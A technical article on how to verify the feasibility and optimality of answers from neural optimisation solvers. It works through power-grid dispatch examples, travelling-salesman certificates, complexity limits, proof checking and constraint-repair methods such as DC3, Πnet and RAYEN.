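# Checking the answers of neural-network solvers for optimisation problems

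## Neural solvers and the four things "correct" can mean

Mathematical optimisation is the search for the best option, such as the cheapest or shortest, that satisfies a set of constraints. Grid operators use it to decide how much each power plant should generate, and delivery firms use it to plan routes. The usual tool is software that searches systematically through the possible options. Researchers first tried neural networks in the 1980s and returned to them around 2015. This time they trained a network on many examples so that it outputs a solution directly, often within milliseconds. Such a network is called a *neural solver*. Its output comes without any evidence that the constraints hold or that no better option exists, so anyone who wants to act on it has to find that evidence another way. Where to look depends on what "correct" means, and it can mean at least four things.

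### Problems whose data vary

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, write an optimisation problem with changing data as

minimise c(x, y) subject to g(x, y) ≤ 0,

where x stands for the data, y for the decision and c for its cost. The function g returns one number per constraint, and a number above zero means that the decision breaks that constraint. (A requirement that two quantities be equal takes two such inequalities, one for each direction.) Filling in x gives an *instance*, one concrete problem. A decision is *feasible* for an instance if it satisfies every constraint, and Φ(x) denotes the lowest cost that any feasible decision can reach. The *optimality gap* of a feasible decision is its relative distance from that lowest cost, or (c(x, y) − Φ(x)) / Φ(x) when costs are positive.

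*Economic dispatch* is the task of choosing the output of each power plant to meet demand at the lowest cost. In a small example, demand is 100 MW for one hour. Plant A costs 20 per MWh and can produce up to 60 MW. Plant B costs 50 per MWh and can produce up to 100 MW. The data x are the demand, the prices and the limits, and the decision y is the pair of outputs. The cheapest plan takes 60 MW from A and 40 MW from B, at a cost of 60 × 20 + 40 × 50 = 3,200. If demand rises to 110 MW, the operator faces a new instance of the same problem.

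Real versions are much larger and are solved repeatedly. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) points out that US system operators solve an economic dispatch every five minutes, on grids with thousands of plants and lines. A fuller version, the optimal power flow problem, also includes the lines that carry the electricity. Engineers solve it with either the full nonlinear physics of the grid (AC-OPF) or a linear approximation (DC-OPF).

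### How a network learns to solve them

Every x has a best y (sometimes several), so solving the problem means evaluating a function from the data x to a decision y. Neural networks are good at approximating functions, and there are two broad ways to train one to do this.

The more obvious way is to imitate solved examples. Someone first solves many instances with an *exact solver*, conventional software that searches until it can bound or prove the optimum within numerical tolerances. Training then adjusts the network until its outputs are close to those solutions. In experiments Van Hentenryck describes, researchers generated 50,000 instances for each of six grids by scaling total demand up or down by as much as 20% and adding noise at each load. Solving them all with Gurobi, a commercial exact solver, took about 12 minutes for a grid with 300 buses (connection points) and almost 66 hours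 for one with 30,000.

The alternative needs no solved examples. It feeds the network's output straight into the cost function c and trains the network to lower the average cost over many instances. It also needs a way to keep the outputs within the constraints, because generating no power would cost the least. Kekatos and Singh, in *Deep Learning Techniques for Solving Optimal Power Flow Problems*, add the constraints to the training objective. Van Hentenryck instead attaches a *repair step*, a calculation that changes the raw output so that it satisfies the constraints, and trains the network with this step in place. On all six grids, networks he trained this way came slightly closer to the optimum than networks of the same design trained on solved examples.

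For routes, the second approach is older. In *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, Bello, Pham and colleagues (2016) had a network sample tours through a set of cities and rewarded it for short ones. They objected to imitation for three reasons: good tours are hard to obtain as training data, the network's performance depends on the quality of those tours, and the user wants a competitive tour more than a copy of another algorithm's results.

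The attraction in both cases is speed, especially when there are many instances to solve. For the largest grids in Van Hentenryck's tests, a network processed 256 instances in about ten milliseconds on one graphics processor, or about 25,000 a second. Gurobi on a single conventional processor would need more than a day to solve 25,000. The comparison is a little generous to the network, since the hardware differs, and the advantage shrinks on small problems. Gurobi solved an instance of the 300-bus grid in 12.6 milliseconds, so a network saves very little time on one such instance, though it saves a lot on thousands. An operator who wants to estimate the risks of the next 24 hours must simulate thousands of scenarios, each with 288 dispatches. By Van Hentenryck's figures, a scenario takes about 15 minutes with conventional optimisation and about five seconds with a network. Kekatos and Singh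 cite speed-ups of up to 200 times for DC-OPF and 35 times for AC-OPF.

### The main kinds

An *optimisation proxy* is a neural solver for one family of problems whose data vary, such as dispatching one grid under changing demand. It usually consists of a network followed by a repair step. Most work on power grids uses proxies, and researchers have developed checks further for them than for other kinds of neural solver.

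Networks for vehicle routing form a second large group. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 344 methods. The most actively studied networks build a route one stop at a time. Others score every possible link between stops in a single pass, and a search routine then assembles the route. Still others start from a complete route and improve it. The survey classes all of them as heuristics, methods that look for good solutions without proving how good they are.

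Graph networks handle problems that one can draw as nodes and links, such as finding the largest set of nodes in which no two are linked. They score each node using information from the nodes around it, which may limit what they can learn. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *FrontierCO*, trained graph networks to choose the extra junctions in a minimum-weight connecting tree. The networks learned quickly when the nodes were points in a plane, where nearby points matter most, but made no progress on graphs without that geometry.

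Unlike the other neural solvers, language models accept the problem in words. Some answer directly. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026), a test by the company Haladir, gave 200 fully specified problems to six models from early 2026, with no solver. The best, GPT-5.2-pro, returned a feasible answer 65% of the time. Other systems have the language model write code that calls an exact solver. The exact solver's guarantees then apply, but only to the problem as the model coded it.

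### Four claims about an answer

Calling a neural solver correct can mean that its answer is feasible, that its answer is close to optimal, that the stated problem matches the real one, or that the solver behaves acceptably on every input it will receive. Any of these can fail while the others appear to hold.

**Feasibility.** Suppose a network receives the two-plant example and outputs 58 MW for A and 41 MW for B. Both numbers are within 2 MW of the optimum and respect the plants' limits. The plan costs 58 × 20 + 41 × 50 = 3,210, only 0.3% more than the optimum. But it supplies 99 MW and demand is 100 MW, so it is infeasible. Strictly speaking, it has no optimality gap, because the gap is defined only for feasible decisions. The cost doesn't reveal the shortfall either. A cost below 3,200 would look suspicious to anyone who knew the optimum, but this plan costs more than the optimum even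 though it supplies too little.

Near misses like this are common. Van Hentenryck reports that plain networks with only each generator's limits built in met the requirement that supply equal demand in 0% of test instances on all six grids, however they were trained. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, where they trained a small language model on solved examples. On a delivery problem with limited vehicle capacity, 59% of its answers were feasible, and those had an average gap of about 6%. In most of the infeasible answers, a vehicle carried slightly more than it could hold. Such errors are to be expected from imitation, which penalises distance from the stored solution regardless of which side of a limit the output falls on.

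**Closeness to the optimum.** Running plant B alone at 100 MW satisfies every constraint in the example, but it costs 5,000, which is 56% more than the optimum. LOOP, one of the methods in Van Hentenryck's comparison, has the same weakness. It maps every network output into the feasible region, so its dispatches are always feasible, but their average gap to the optimum was between 32% and 53% on the six grids. A proxy with a different repair step stayed below 1.5% on the same instances. Tso and colleagues found a milder case among language models asked to decide which warehouses to open. On average, 85% of the answers were feasible, but none came within 0.1% of the optimum. That threshold is strict, so the answers were not necessarily bad, but a user could not tell from an answer's feasibility whether a cheaper one existed.

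**Match between the stated problem and the real one.** If someone types "maximise" instead of "minimise", an exact solver will return the same plan, B alone at 100 MW, and correctly label it optimal. *OptArgus* (2026), a study of the errors language models make when writing optimisation models, includes this mistake among its categories and notes that the result can be close to the worst possible for the business. A neural solver would make the same mistake, because it is trained either to imitate solutions to the stated problem or to lower the stated cost.

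Language models can make slips of this kind very often when they write the problem down. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) cites a test on problems built up from several parts, in which the model DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote code that yielded a feasible solution 91.1% of the time but stated the right problem only 0.5% of the time. Newer models have done far better on real commissions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OR-License*, gave eleven language models with coding tools 31 tasks from paid consulting projects and checked the answers against the clients' original requirements. Pass rates ranged from 45% to 88% across the models, and the answers that passed were on average within about 3% of the experts' in quality. Some failures came from misreading what the client wanted and others from ordinary programming errors, so the pass rate doesn't measure only whether the models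 stated the right problem.

**Behaviour on every input.** LEHD, a network that builds tours for the travelling-salesman problem, has an average gap of 0.72% on a standard test. On that test its tours are valid and short, and they answer the right question. Feng and colleagues ran it on instances from public libraries and competitions, and the gap rose to 10% on the easier set and 77% on the harder one, which includes instances with up to ten million cities. Their gap cannot exceed 100%, and they assign 100% to any run that produces no valid tour within an hour, so the 77% mixes long tours with missing ones. Either is a failure for a user who needs a route. They attribute much of the decline to the usual practice of training and testing on artificial instances of the same size.

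Many routing networks did worse than simple rules, such as always driving to the nearest unserved customer, when Ba and colleagues tested them on instances unlike their training data. Networks for power grids face similar shifts because lines and plants go in and out of service. Kekatos and Singh name such changes and constraint violations as the two main difficulties in learning optimal power flow. Even on inputs like the training data, a network with a good average can give a few very bad answers.

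Feasibility and closeness to the optimum concern one answer to one instance, so a user can check them for each answer and turn to a *fallback*, such as an exact solver, when a check fails. The solver's behaviour on inputs that never arrive hardly matters to that user, but it matters a great deal to someone who must approve the solver before it runs, particularly if nothing will check its answers afterwards. Neither person learns from these checks whether the problem was the right one to solve.

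### What an exact solver reports

An exact solver also returns a decision, along with a *lower bound* and a stopping status. The lower bound is a number that the solver has proved to be no greater than the lowest possible cost. The stopping status records why the search ended.

An exact solver computes the lower bound as it searches. It typically splits the problem into parts and solves a *relaxation* of each, an easier version with some constraints loosened, whose optimal cost cannot be higher than that of the part itself. If the relaxed cost is higher than the cost of the best feasible decision found so far, the solver can discard the part without searching it. Bello and colleagues describe Concorde, a well-known exact solver for the travelling-salesman problem, as working this way. When the best feasible cost and the lower bound meet, within a small tolerance, the solver stops with the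 status "optimal". If time runs out first, the user still has both numbers. For example, a route of 1,030 km with a lower bound of 1,000 km is at most 3% longer than the shortest route.

Tso and colleagues explain Gurobi's statuses. "Optimal" means the solver has proved that no feasible solution has a better objective value. "Infeasible" means no decision satisfies all the constraints, and on request Gurobi can extract a minimal set of constraints that cannot hold together. If demand in the two-plant example were 170 MW, that set would contain the demand requirement and the two plant limits, which add up to only 160 MW. A plain network given the same data would still output two numbers. Recognising that an instance has no solution is a separate skill for a neural solver, and *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) trains language models specifically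 for it.

Many respected conventional solvers are heuristic and also give no bound on the quality of their answers. Feng and colleagues chose the reference solvers they considered the best available for eight classic problems. Of these, Gurobi, CPLEX and SCIP-Jack are exact, but the ones for the travelling-salesman and vehicle-routing problems are not. Exact solvers can also run out of time, and Tso and colleagues had to discard the tasks on which Gurobi could not prove optimality within its time limit. But an exact solver that stops early reports a status other than "optimal" and the remaining gap. By contrast, Chen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that guarantees of quality for optimisation proxies had remained "largely empirical", meaning that they rested on how well the proxy had done on test instances.

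## Why some answers can be checked quickly and others cannot

To check that the plan of 60 MW from plant A and 40 MW from plant B is feasible, a program adds the two outputs, compares the total with the demand of 100 MW, and compares each output with its plant's limit. Real instances can have millions of constraints, but the program still substitutes the answer into each one and sees whether it holds. The work usually grows in proportion to the size of the problem, and is the same whether the answer came from a network, an exact solver or a guess.

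A plan that costs 3,200 is optimal only if no other feasible pair of outputs costs less. Substitution can't prove this, because it checks one pair at a time and there are infinitely many. A proof has to cover all the alternatives at once, and whether a short one exists depends on the problem.

### Linear problems and on/off decisions

For the two plants, the argument is short. Let a and b be the outputs of A and B. The cost, 20a + 50b, equals 50(a + b) − 30a. Every feasible plan has a + b = 100 and a no greater than 60, so every feasible plan costs at least 50 × 100 − 30 × 60 = 3,200. The plan of 60 and 40 costs exactly 3,200, so no feasible plan costs less.

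The numbers 50 and 30 are prices on the demand requirement and on A's limit, and together they form a *dual solution*. The example is a *linear program*, a problem whose cost and constraints use only sums of variables multiplied by fixed numbers. A classical theorem guarantees that every linear program with an optimal solution also has a dual solution whose bound equals the optimal cost. The certificate is therefore one number per constraint, and checking it takes little more than one pass of multiplication and addition over the data. Basic economic dispatch and DC-OPF with linear costs both have such certificates, but if a neural solver outputs only a plan, the user must find the prices.

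On/off decisions spoil this. Suppose plant B cannot run below 50 MW, so that it is either off or producing between 50 and 100 MW. The cheapest plan is now 50 MW from each plant, at 3,500. In the usual relaxation B may be "partly on", the old plan of 60 and 40 is still allowed, and the lower bound stays at 3,200. To close the gap, the proof has to split into two cases:

- If B is off, A's 60 MW cannot meet the demand.
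- If B is on, the cost equals 20(a + b) + 30b, which is at least 2,000 + 1,500 = 3,500.

Each case has a short proof, and together the cases cover every plan. But 40 such plants have about a trillion on/off combinations. A good solver rules out most of them in large groups, though it is not guaranteed to find such groups every time.

### NP, coNP and the shortest tour

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by whether their answers have short certificates, which are proofs that a program can check quickly. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A question is in the class NP if every "yes" has such a certificate. For example, "Is there a tour of these cities shorter than 1,000 km?" is in NP because a tour of that length is the certificate. A question is in the class coNP if every "no" has one. "Is this tour the shortest?" is in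 coNP because a shorter tour proves the "no", but nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would prove every "yes" to this question.

There is good reason to expect that some optimal travelling-salesman tours have no short certificate, meaning a proof of optimality that can be checked quickly. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1977), in *On the Complexity of Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, proved that recognising a suboptimal tour is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that a quick program can translate any other question in NP into it. De Biasi (2014), in *Minimal TSP Tour is coNP-Complete*, states the equivalent result that deciding whether a tour is minimal is coNP-complete. If every optimal tour had a short certificate, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe that they differ, though nobody has proved it.

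To prove the result, Papadimitriou and Steiglitz first consider towns, some pairs of which are linked by a road. They show that deciding whether a round trip along the roads can visit every town once is NP-complete, even given a path that visits every town once but whose two ends are not linked. They then set the distance between linked towns to 1 and between unlinked towns to 2. With ten towns, closing the path into a tour gives a length of 9 + 2 = 11, and a tour of length 10 exists exactly when the round trip does. A proof that 11 is optimal would therefore also prove that there is no round trip.

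Proving that a tour is merely close to optimal runs into the same difficulty. If the distance between unlinked towns is 12, the closed path has length 21, while a round trip would still have length 10, so a proof that the closed path is at most twice as long as the shortest tour would rule out a round trip. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz extend this to any fixed percentage by making the unlinked distances large enough. They point out that their argument depends on allowing arbitrary distances. If a detour through a third town is never shorter than the direct route, as with straight-line distances, quick algorithms can guarantee a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest.

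All of this concerns the worst case, and some instances of hard problems have very short proofs. *frb100-40 After Two Decades* (2026) gives one for a graph of 4,000 nodes. The task is to choose as many nodes as possible with no two linked. The nodes fall into 100 groups of 40, and every node is linked to all the others in its group. A valid choice can therefore include at most one node from each group, or 100 in total, and the paper lists 100 nodes that work. A program can check them by scanning all 572,774 links and confirming that none joins two of the chosen nodes.

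### The 85,900-city tour

The largest instance in TSPLIB, a standard collection of travelling-salesman problems, has 85,900 cities. The earliest entry in the University of Waterloo's list of record tours for it is a tour of length 142,514,146 that David S. Johnson found in June 1991. On 2 May 2004, Keld Helsgaun's heuristic program LKH found a tour of length 142,382,641, about 0.09% shorter. Adding up the tour's 85,900 distances was enough to confirm its length, but nobody yet knew whether a shorter tour existed.

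The exact solver Concorde proved that no shorter tour exists. According to the University of Waterloo's *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900* (2007), the computation ran between February 2005 and April 2006, on clusters of machines when they were otherwise free. It used about 136 CPU years, the equivalent of one processor working for 136 years. Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, including Helsgaun, then published a certificate and a program to check it in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (2009). The check took 568.9 hours, or about 24 days, on one processor. That is about 1/2,100 of the CPU time Concorde used, but still far more than it takes to confirm the tour's length by adding up its distances.

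The certificate works like the two-case proof for plant B. It divides the tours into cases so that every tour falls into exactly one, and stores a dual solution for each case. The checker, 6,646 lines of C, confirms that the lower bound in every case is above 142,382,640. All the distances are whole numbers, so no tour can be shorter than 142,382,641. Checking the bounds in all the cases took 70 seconds. Almost all of the 24 days went into confirming that 826 of the inequalities in the relaxation hold for every tour.

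The proof of exact optimality also established more than most users would need. Before any division into cases, the relaxation gave a lower bound of about 142,381,678, so Helsgaun's tour was known to be within 0.0007% of the optimum. That guarantee would be enough for someone planning deliveries.

Applegate and colleagues give no running time for Helsgaun's search, but a newer case lets us compare the time needed to find a tour with the time needed to prove it optimal. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes how researchers found the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. Helsgaun received the data on 10 December 2024, had a good tour within an hour, and the next day had one of 15,386,177 seconds. Proving that tour optimal took about three months and, on a very rough estimate, 44 CPU years. Concorde used his tour in the proof to discard cases that could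 not beat it. It could not have checked every tour one at a time, because there are roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros of them, according to the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*.

### Proving that nothing better exists

An optimality claim says that a solution with this cost exists and that no solution with a lower cost does. The difference between these two parts is easiest to see with logical formulas, whose variables are either true or false. A formula is *satisfiable* if some assignment of values makes it true, and that assignment is its certificate. A proof that a formula is unsatisfiable has to rule out every assignment.

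A colouring puzzle named after the mathematician Issai Schur gives a small example. The task is to colour the numbers from 1 to n so that no sum a + b = c has all its numbers in one colour, where a and b may be equal. With red and blue, this is possible up to n = 4, with 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue. It is impossible for n = 5 because each choice of colour forces the next. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2. This makes 4 red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 blue because 1 + 3 = 4. Then 5 cannot be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5.

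With five colours, showing that a valid colouring exists is far easier than proving that none does. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) reports that a computer can find a valid colouring of the numbers up to 160 in less than a minute. Proving that none exists for the numbers up to 161 took over 14 CPU years and produced a proof of more than two petabytes, or two million gigabytes. An earlier puzzle, about splitting numbers into two sets so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple such as 3, 4, 5, shows the same contrast. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) gives a split of the numbers up to 7,824 that a computer can check in a second. The paper's proof that no such split exists for the numbers up to 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes.

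Checking the proof for five colours took a little over 36 CPU years, more than twice as long as finding it. The 85,900-city certificate was much quicker to check than to find, but *The Refutation Gap* (2026) reports that, for a set of smaller optimality proofs, checking took 1.9 times as long as solving at the median. Even a slow check makes an answer more trustworthy, because solvers are large programs with many optimisations, any of which could contain a bug, whereas a checker can be much simpler. Heule used a checker that had itself been formally proved correct.

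Exact solvers for integer programs, which include on/off decisions, can also record their steps in a certificate. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes an option to write one for SCIP's main search and reports an overhead no greater than the solving time. Whether a check is practical can depend on how the search divides the problem. For one case of a mathematical conjecture, earlier researchers expected a certificate of over one terabyte, too large for the checker. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) reports that dividing the problem into 38 parts gave certificates that the checker validated in 1,970 seconds of processor time.

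Proving that an instance has no feasible solution also means proving that something does not exist. Such a proof is easy to check for linear programs, as in the two-plant example with a demand of 170 MW. For problems with on/off choices or routes, it can require the same division into cases as a proof of optimality.

### When feasibility is expensive to check

Some constraints require a plan to work in every one of a set of cases. Grid operators commonly require a dispatch to survive the loss of any single plant or line. The plan of 60 MW from A and 40 MW from B passes the ordinary checks and survives the loss of A, provided that B can raise its output to 100 MW in time. If B fails, A can supply only 60 MW, and 40 MW of demand goes unserved. No plan for these two plants can meet the requirement, which isn't apparent from the ordinary constraints.

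On a real grid, a program has to recalculate the flows for each possible failure. A grid with 10,000 components needs 10,000 calculations, or about 50 million to cover every pair of simultaneous failures. If operators may adjust the plants after a failure, each calculation becomes a search for an adjustment that works. Checking that the grid can withstand any combination of demands within a range is harder still, because there are infinitely many combinations and the checker has to find the worst one. That search is itself an optimisation problem, and its answer may have no short certificate. Checking that a neural network respects the constraints for every input in a range is difficult for the same reason.

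Other constraints cannot be checked by substituting an answer into a formula. For instance, engineers simulate the grid to find out whether generators stay synchronised in the seconds after a short circuit. Each check requires one simulation for every disturbance they consider, and the result is only as reliable as the simulator. If the simulation includes random events, a finite number of runs can estimate the risk but cannot prove that the constraint is met.

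### What training cannot guarantee

Training cannot always produce a network so accurate that its answers need no checking. Approximation theorems guarantee that some network comes as close as desired to any continuous function, but training also has to find that network. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* shows that this can be impossible for three standard minimisation problems, used for tasks such as reconstructing a medical image from incomplete measurements. For any chosen number of digits of accuracy, there are classes of instances for which networks that accurate exist, but no algorithm can produce one from training data. On the same classes, training can reach a lower accuracy but may need arbitrarily many examples, while a limited number is enough for a still lower accuracy.

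The obstacle arises because a computer can read the data to any precision but never exactly. In an example much simpler than those in the paper, two power plants, A and B, can each supply the whole demand of 100 MW, and their prices agree in every digit read so far. A program must stop reading at some point and choose a plan. If it assigns everything to A, the next digit may show that B is cheaper, making the optimal plan 100 MW from B. Assigning 50 MW to each plant keeps both outputs within 50 MW of an optimal plan, and no program can guarantee anything closer.

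All these plans cost the same to every digit the program has read, so the user loses almost nothing. The theorem also measures accuracy by the distance between the network's output and a true minimiser, but a decision can be far from the minimiser and cost hardly more. In image reconstruction, though, the minimiser is the picture itself, so the distance matters.

The result rules out a general guarantee that training will produce an accurate network whenever one exists. It does not cover every family of problems. The same paper gives conditions, typical of magnetic resonance imaging, under which an algorithm does compute accurate and stable networks. Even where the guarantee is impossible, a network can still solve a particular instance correctly, and a user can confirm the answer by substituting it into the problem or comparing its objective value with a lower bound.

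Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in Numerics*, take this approach to networks that solve differential equations, which describe how quantities such as heat change over space and time. They argue that guarantees before training are generally out of reach, so the network has to be checked afterwards, and that this check need not depend on how the network was obtained. For the heat equation, they insert the network's output into the equation and measure how far the equation is from holding, then measure how far the output is from the known starting temperatures. If the network has the right values at the boundary and is smooth enough, they can use a known inequality to calculate an upper limit on the output's error from these two measurements, without knowing the true solution.

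The measurements must also be rigorous, because the equation could hold at every sampled point and fail in between. Haugen and colleagues divide the region into small boxes, evaluate the network at the centre of each, and prove how much its output and derivatives can vary within the box. In a first demonstration, they computed the integral of the square of one network's output as 1.354, with a proved error of at most 0.033. This tests one part of the method, since the integral is not the network's distance from the true solution. The work also grows quickly with the number of layers and the order of the derivatives, and they restrict their bounds on second and third derivatives to networks with two hidden layers. They say the resulting error limits are often pessimistic, so a user with a strict tolerance may reject a network that is accurate enough.

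### Claims and their checks

| Claim | What certifies it | Cost of the check | Problem types |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer satisfies the stated constraints | The answer itself | One substitution per constraint | Dispatch, routing, selecting nodes in a graph |
| The answer survives every listed failure | The answer, with a workable adjustment for each failure where the rules allow one | One calculation per failure; 50 million for all pairs of 10,000 components | Secure operation of power grids |
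| The answer satisfies a constraint without a formula | A simulation that the user trusts | One simulation per disturbance; random events leave only an estimate | Grid stability, engineering design |
| The answer is not optimal | A cheaper feasible answer | Substitution and a comparison of costs | All optimisation problems |
| The answer is optimal, in a linear program | A dual solution whose bound equals the cost | About one pass over the data | Basic economic dispatch, DC-OPF with linear costs |
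| The answer is within a stated percentage of the optimum | A lower bound with its proof | Low for a dual solution of a linear program or relaxation; higher if the relaxation's own inequalities need proof | Any minimisation problem with a good enough relaxation |
| The answer is optimal, in a problem with discrete choices | A division into cases with a lower bound for each | From one scan of a graph to 24 days for the 85,900-city tour; no short certificate expected in general | Routing, on/off scheduling of plants |
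| No feasible answer exists | Constraints that add up to a contradiction, or a proof covering every case | Low for linear programs; 36 CPU years for the five-colour puzzle | Overloaded grids, impossible timetables, logical formulas |
| A network is within a stated distance of a differential equation's solution | A proved limit on how far the network fails the equation and its starting conditions | Evaluations and derivative bounds over a fine grid of boxes | Heat equation and others with a suitable error inequality |

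## Checking and repairing constraint violations

A plan that takes 58 MW from plant A and 41 MW from plant B falls 1 MW short of a 100 MW demand. An optimisation proxy's repair step can often make up the shortfall, so that the user doesn't have to call an exact solver. Repair steps can fail too, so the user still needs a check that doesn't rely on the proxy.

### The check

The check should start from the original demand, prices and limits in the operator's files. Networks usually work on rescaled numbers. If the rescaling code reads a limit in the wrong unit, the network's answer and any violation computed by the same code will be wrong in the same way. A separate program that converts the answer back to megawatts and substitutes it into every constraint would expose the mistake. This program should test the rounded numbers that will be sent to the plants. If 1,000 plants each round their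 output to the nearest 0.1 MW, the total can change by up to 50 MW.

Computers store most decimals inexactly, so an answer rarely meets an equality to the last digit, and the check needs a tolerance. A common rule accepts a violation of at most

absolute tolerance + relative tolerance × |limit|.

The absolute part of the tolerance matters for limits near zero, and the relative part grows with the limit. With an absolute part of 0.01 MW and a relative part of 0.01%, a demand of 100 MW allows an error of 0.02 MW, and a national demand of 50,000 MW allows about 5 MW. The unit also matters, because engineers often express power in multiples of 100 MW, and in that unit a tolerance of 0.001 means 0.1 MW.

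*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as solved if its largest violation is at most 0.001 and its optimality gap is at most 5%. Grontas and colleagues see little benefit in reducing violations below 0.00001. A loose tolerance can make an answer's cost look too low. If the check allowed an error of 1 MW, a plan of 60 MW from A and 39 MW from B would pass at a cost of 3,150, 50 less than the true optimum. A negative optimality gap is therefore a warning sign, at least when the reference cost is the true optimum. Grontas and colleagues set negative gaps to zero, so their gaps mean little without the violations.

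An average can hide a large violation. If one line out of 100 exceeds its limit by 5 MW and the others are within theirs, the average violation is only 0.05 MW, but the overloaded line may still trip. For each type of constraint, the program should report the largest violation, the average, and the share of instances that exceed the tolerance.

It can then accept an answer if every violation is within tolerance, and otherwise repair it and check the result again. An answer that still fails goes to the fallback. A calculation that breaks down may return the special value "not a number", and in most languages any test of whether that value is larger or smaller than another number comes out false. A program that only rejects answers whose violation is above the tolerance would therefore accept an answer whose violation is "not a number", so it is safer to accept only answers whose violation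 is at or below the tolerance.

### Repairing the two-plant plan

For economic dispatch, Van Hentenryck uses a *proportional-response* repair, which moves every plant by the same fraction of its remaining capacity. The network's final layer already keeps each output within its plant's limits. If the total is too low, the repair calculates

ζ = (demand − total output) / (total capacity − total output)

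and raises each plant by ζ times the distance to its maximum. If the total is too high, it lowers each plant towards its minimum in the same way. In the example, ζ = (100 − 99) / (160 − 99) = 1/61. Plant A has 2 MW to spare and rises to 58.03 MW, while B has 59 MW to spare and rises to 41.97 MW. The plan now meets demand at a cost of 3,259.02, about 1.8% above the optimum.

This works because the increases add up to the shortfall, and no plant passes its maximum as long as ζ is at most 1. If demand exceeds total capacity, ζ is greater than 1. With a demand of 170 MW, for example, ζ is 71/61 and the formula sets B to 109.67 MW, above its limit of 100 MW. The guarantee also covers only the total and the plants' maximum outputs. If B could not run below 50 MW, the repaired plan of 58.03 and 41.97 MW would still be infeasible.

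Van Hentenryck adds a second repair, for reserves, the spare capacity that operators keep ready for emergencies. Suppose A can hold at most 10 MW in reserve and B at most 20 MW, and the operator requires 25 MW. After the first repair, A has only 1.97 MW to spare, so the reserves total 21.97 MW. The reserve repair shifts 3.03 MW of production from A to B. Total production stays the same, with A producing 55 MW and B 45 MW, and the reserves rise to exactly 25 MW. Both repairs need only a few passes over the list of plants.

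Other ways of repairing the original plan give different costs. The nearest feasible plan adds half a megawatt to each plant and costs 3,245. Adding the whole missing megawatt to A, the cheaper plant, gives a plan that costs 3,230. Hybrid solvers can make such a repair before they bound the answer's distance from the optimum.

### Penalties and correction steps

The simplest way to discourage violations is to penalise them during training. This works for any constraint whose violation has a usable gradient, and it does not slow the network's answers, but it does not guarantee that those answers will satisfy the constraints.

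One reason is that the penalty can change which plan is best. Suppose the training objective adds w times the square of the shortfall. With A at its maximum, generating s MW less at plant B cuts the cost by 50s and adds a penalty of ws², so the best shortfall is 25/w MW. With w = 50, even a perfectly trained network would supply half a megawatt too little. Another reason is that training reduces the average error over examples without limiting the error on a new instance. Van Hentenryck describes a version that raises the penalties wherever violations persist. This reduces violations, sometimes substantially, but the network still breaks some constraint on almost every unseen instance.

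In DC3, a method from 2021, the network outputs only some of the variables, and a further calculation uses the equalities to find the rest. If the network outputs 62 MW for A, the demand requirement sets B to 38 MW. A few gradient steps then reduce any violations of the inequalities, here by lowering A towards 60 MW and raising B to match. Linear equalities hold up to rounding error, but nonlinear ones need an iterative method, which may diverge. DC3 does not guarantee that its gradient steps will be enough to satisfy the inequalities.

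Nguyen and Donti (2025) show in *FSNet* that the remaining violation depends heavily on the size of those steps. On 2,000 convex instances with cone-shaped constraints, ten steps at the default size of 10⁻⁷ left an average inequality violation of 0.024, summed over the constraints of an instance. Taking 5,000 such steps took about 500 times as long and still left 0.010. With a step size of 10⁻³, ten steps reduced the violation to 0.000 at the three decimals reported, but with 10⁻² the calculation diverged and the violation exceeded 10³⁰. These tests used a trained network, and large steps can also destabilise training. Donti co-authored both DC3 and FSNet, so the tests were not run by an outside rival.

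### Layers that output a feasible point

OptNet, from 2017, places a quadratic program inside a network. A quadratic program has a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and solving one can give the feasible point nearest to the network's raw output. The result is feasible within the solver's tolerance if a feasible point exists and the solver converges, but every answer requires solving an optimisation problem. When Nguyen and Donti used OptNet's solver on 2,000 quadratic programs, average violations were below 10⁻¹², but the batch took 13.7 seconds. OSQP, a conventional solver, solved the original problems without the network in 3.8 seconds.

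Πnet finds the nearest feasible point faster. It separates the equalities from simple limits on each variable or group of variables, then alternates between correcting for each. The limits may change from one instance to the next, but the constraints must be convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two feasible points is also feasible. This includes linear constraints and many curved ones, but not on/off choices or the full AC equations. Grontas and colleagues prove that the iterations converge to the nearest feasible point under a mild condition, roughly that the inequalities leave some slack. In practice, Πnet stops after a fixed number of iterations, when the equalities hold but the inequalities may hold only approximately. A dispatch could therefore meet demand exactly while plant A runs slightly above 60 MW.

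RAYEN, from 2023, avoids iterations by drawing a line from a known feasible point to the network's output and stopping at the boundary. At a demand of 100 MW, the two plants can share production in any way that keeps A between 0 and 60 MW. Suppose RAYEN starts from the midpoint of that range, with A producing 30 MW and the other plant 70 MW. If the network's output is 66 MW and 34 MW, RAYEN stops at 60 MW and 40 MW. This guarantees feasibility up to rounding error for several types of convex constraint. According to Grontas and colleagues, however, RAYEN requires a lot of computation in advance and does not directly handle constraints that depend on the network's input. Changing demand creates such a constraint. If demand rises to 110 MW, the starting point is no longer feasible because it supplies only 100 MW.

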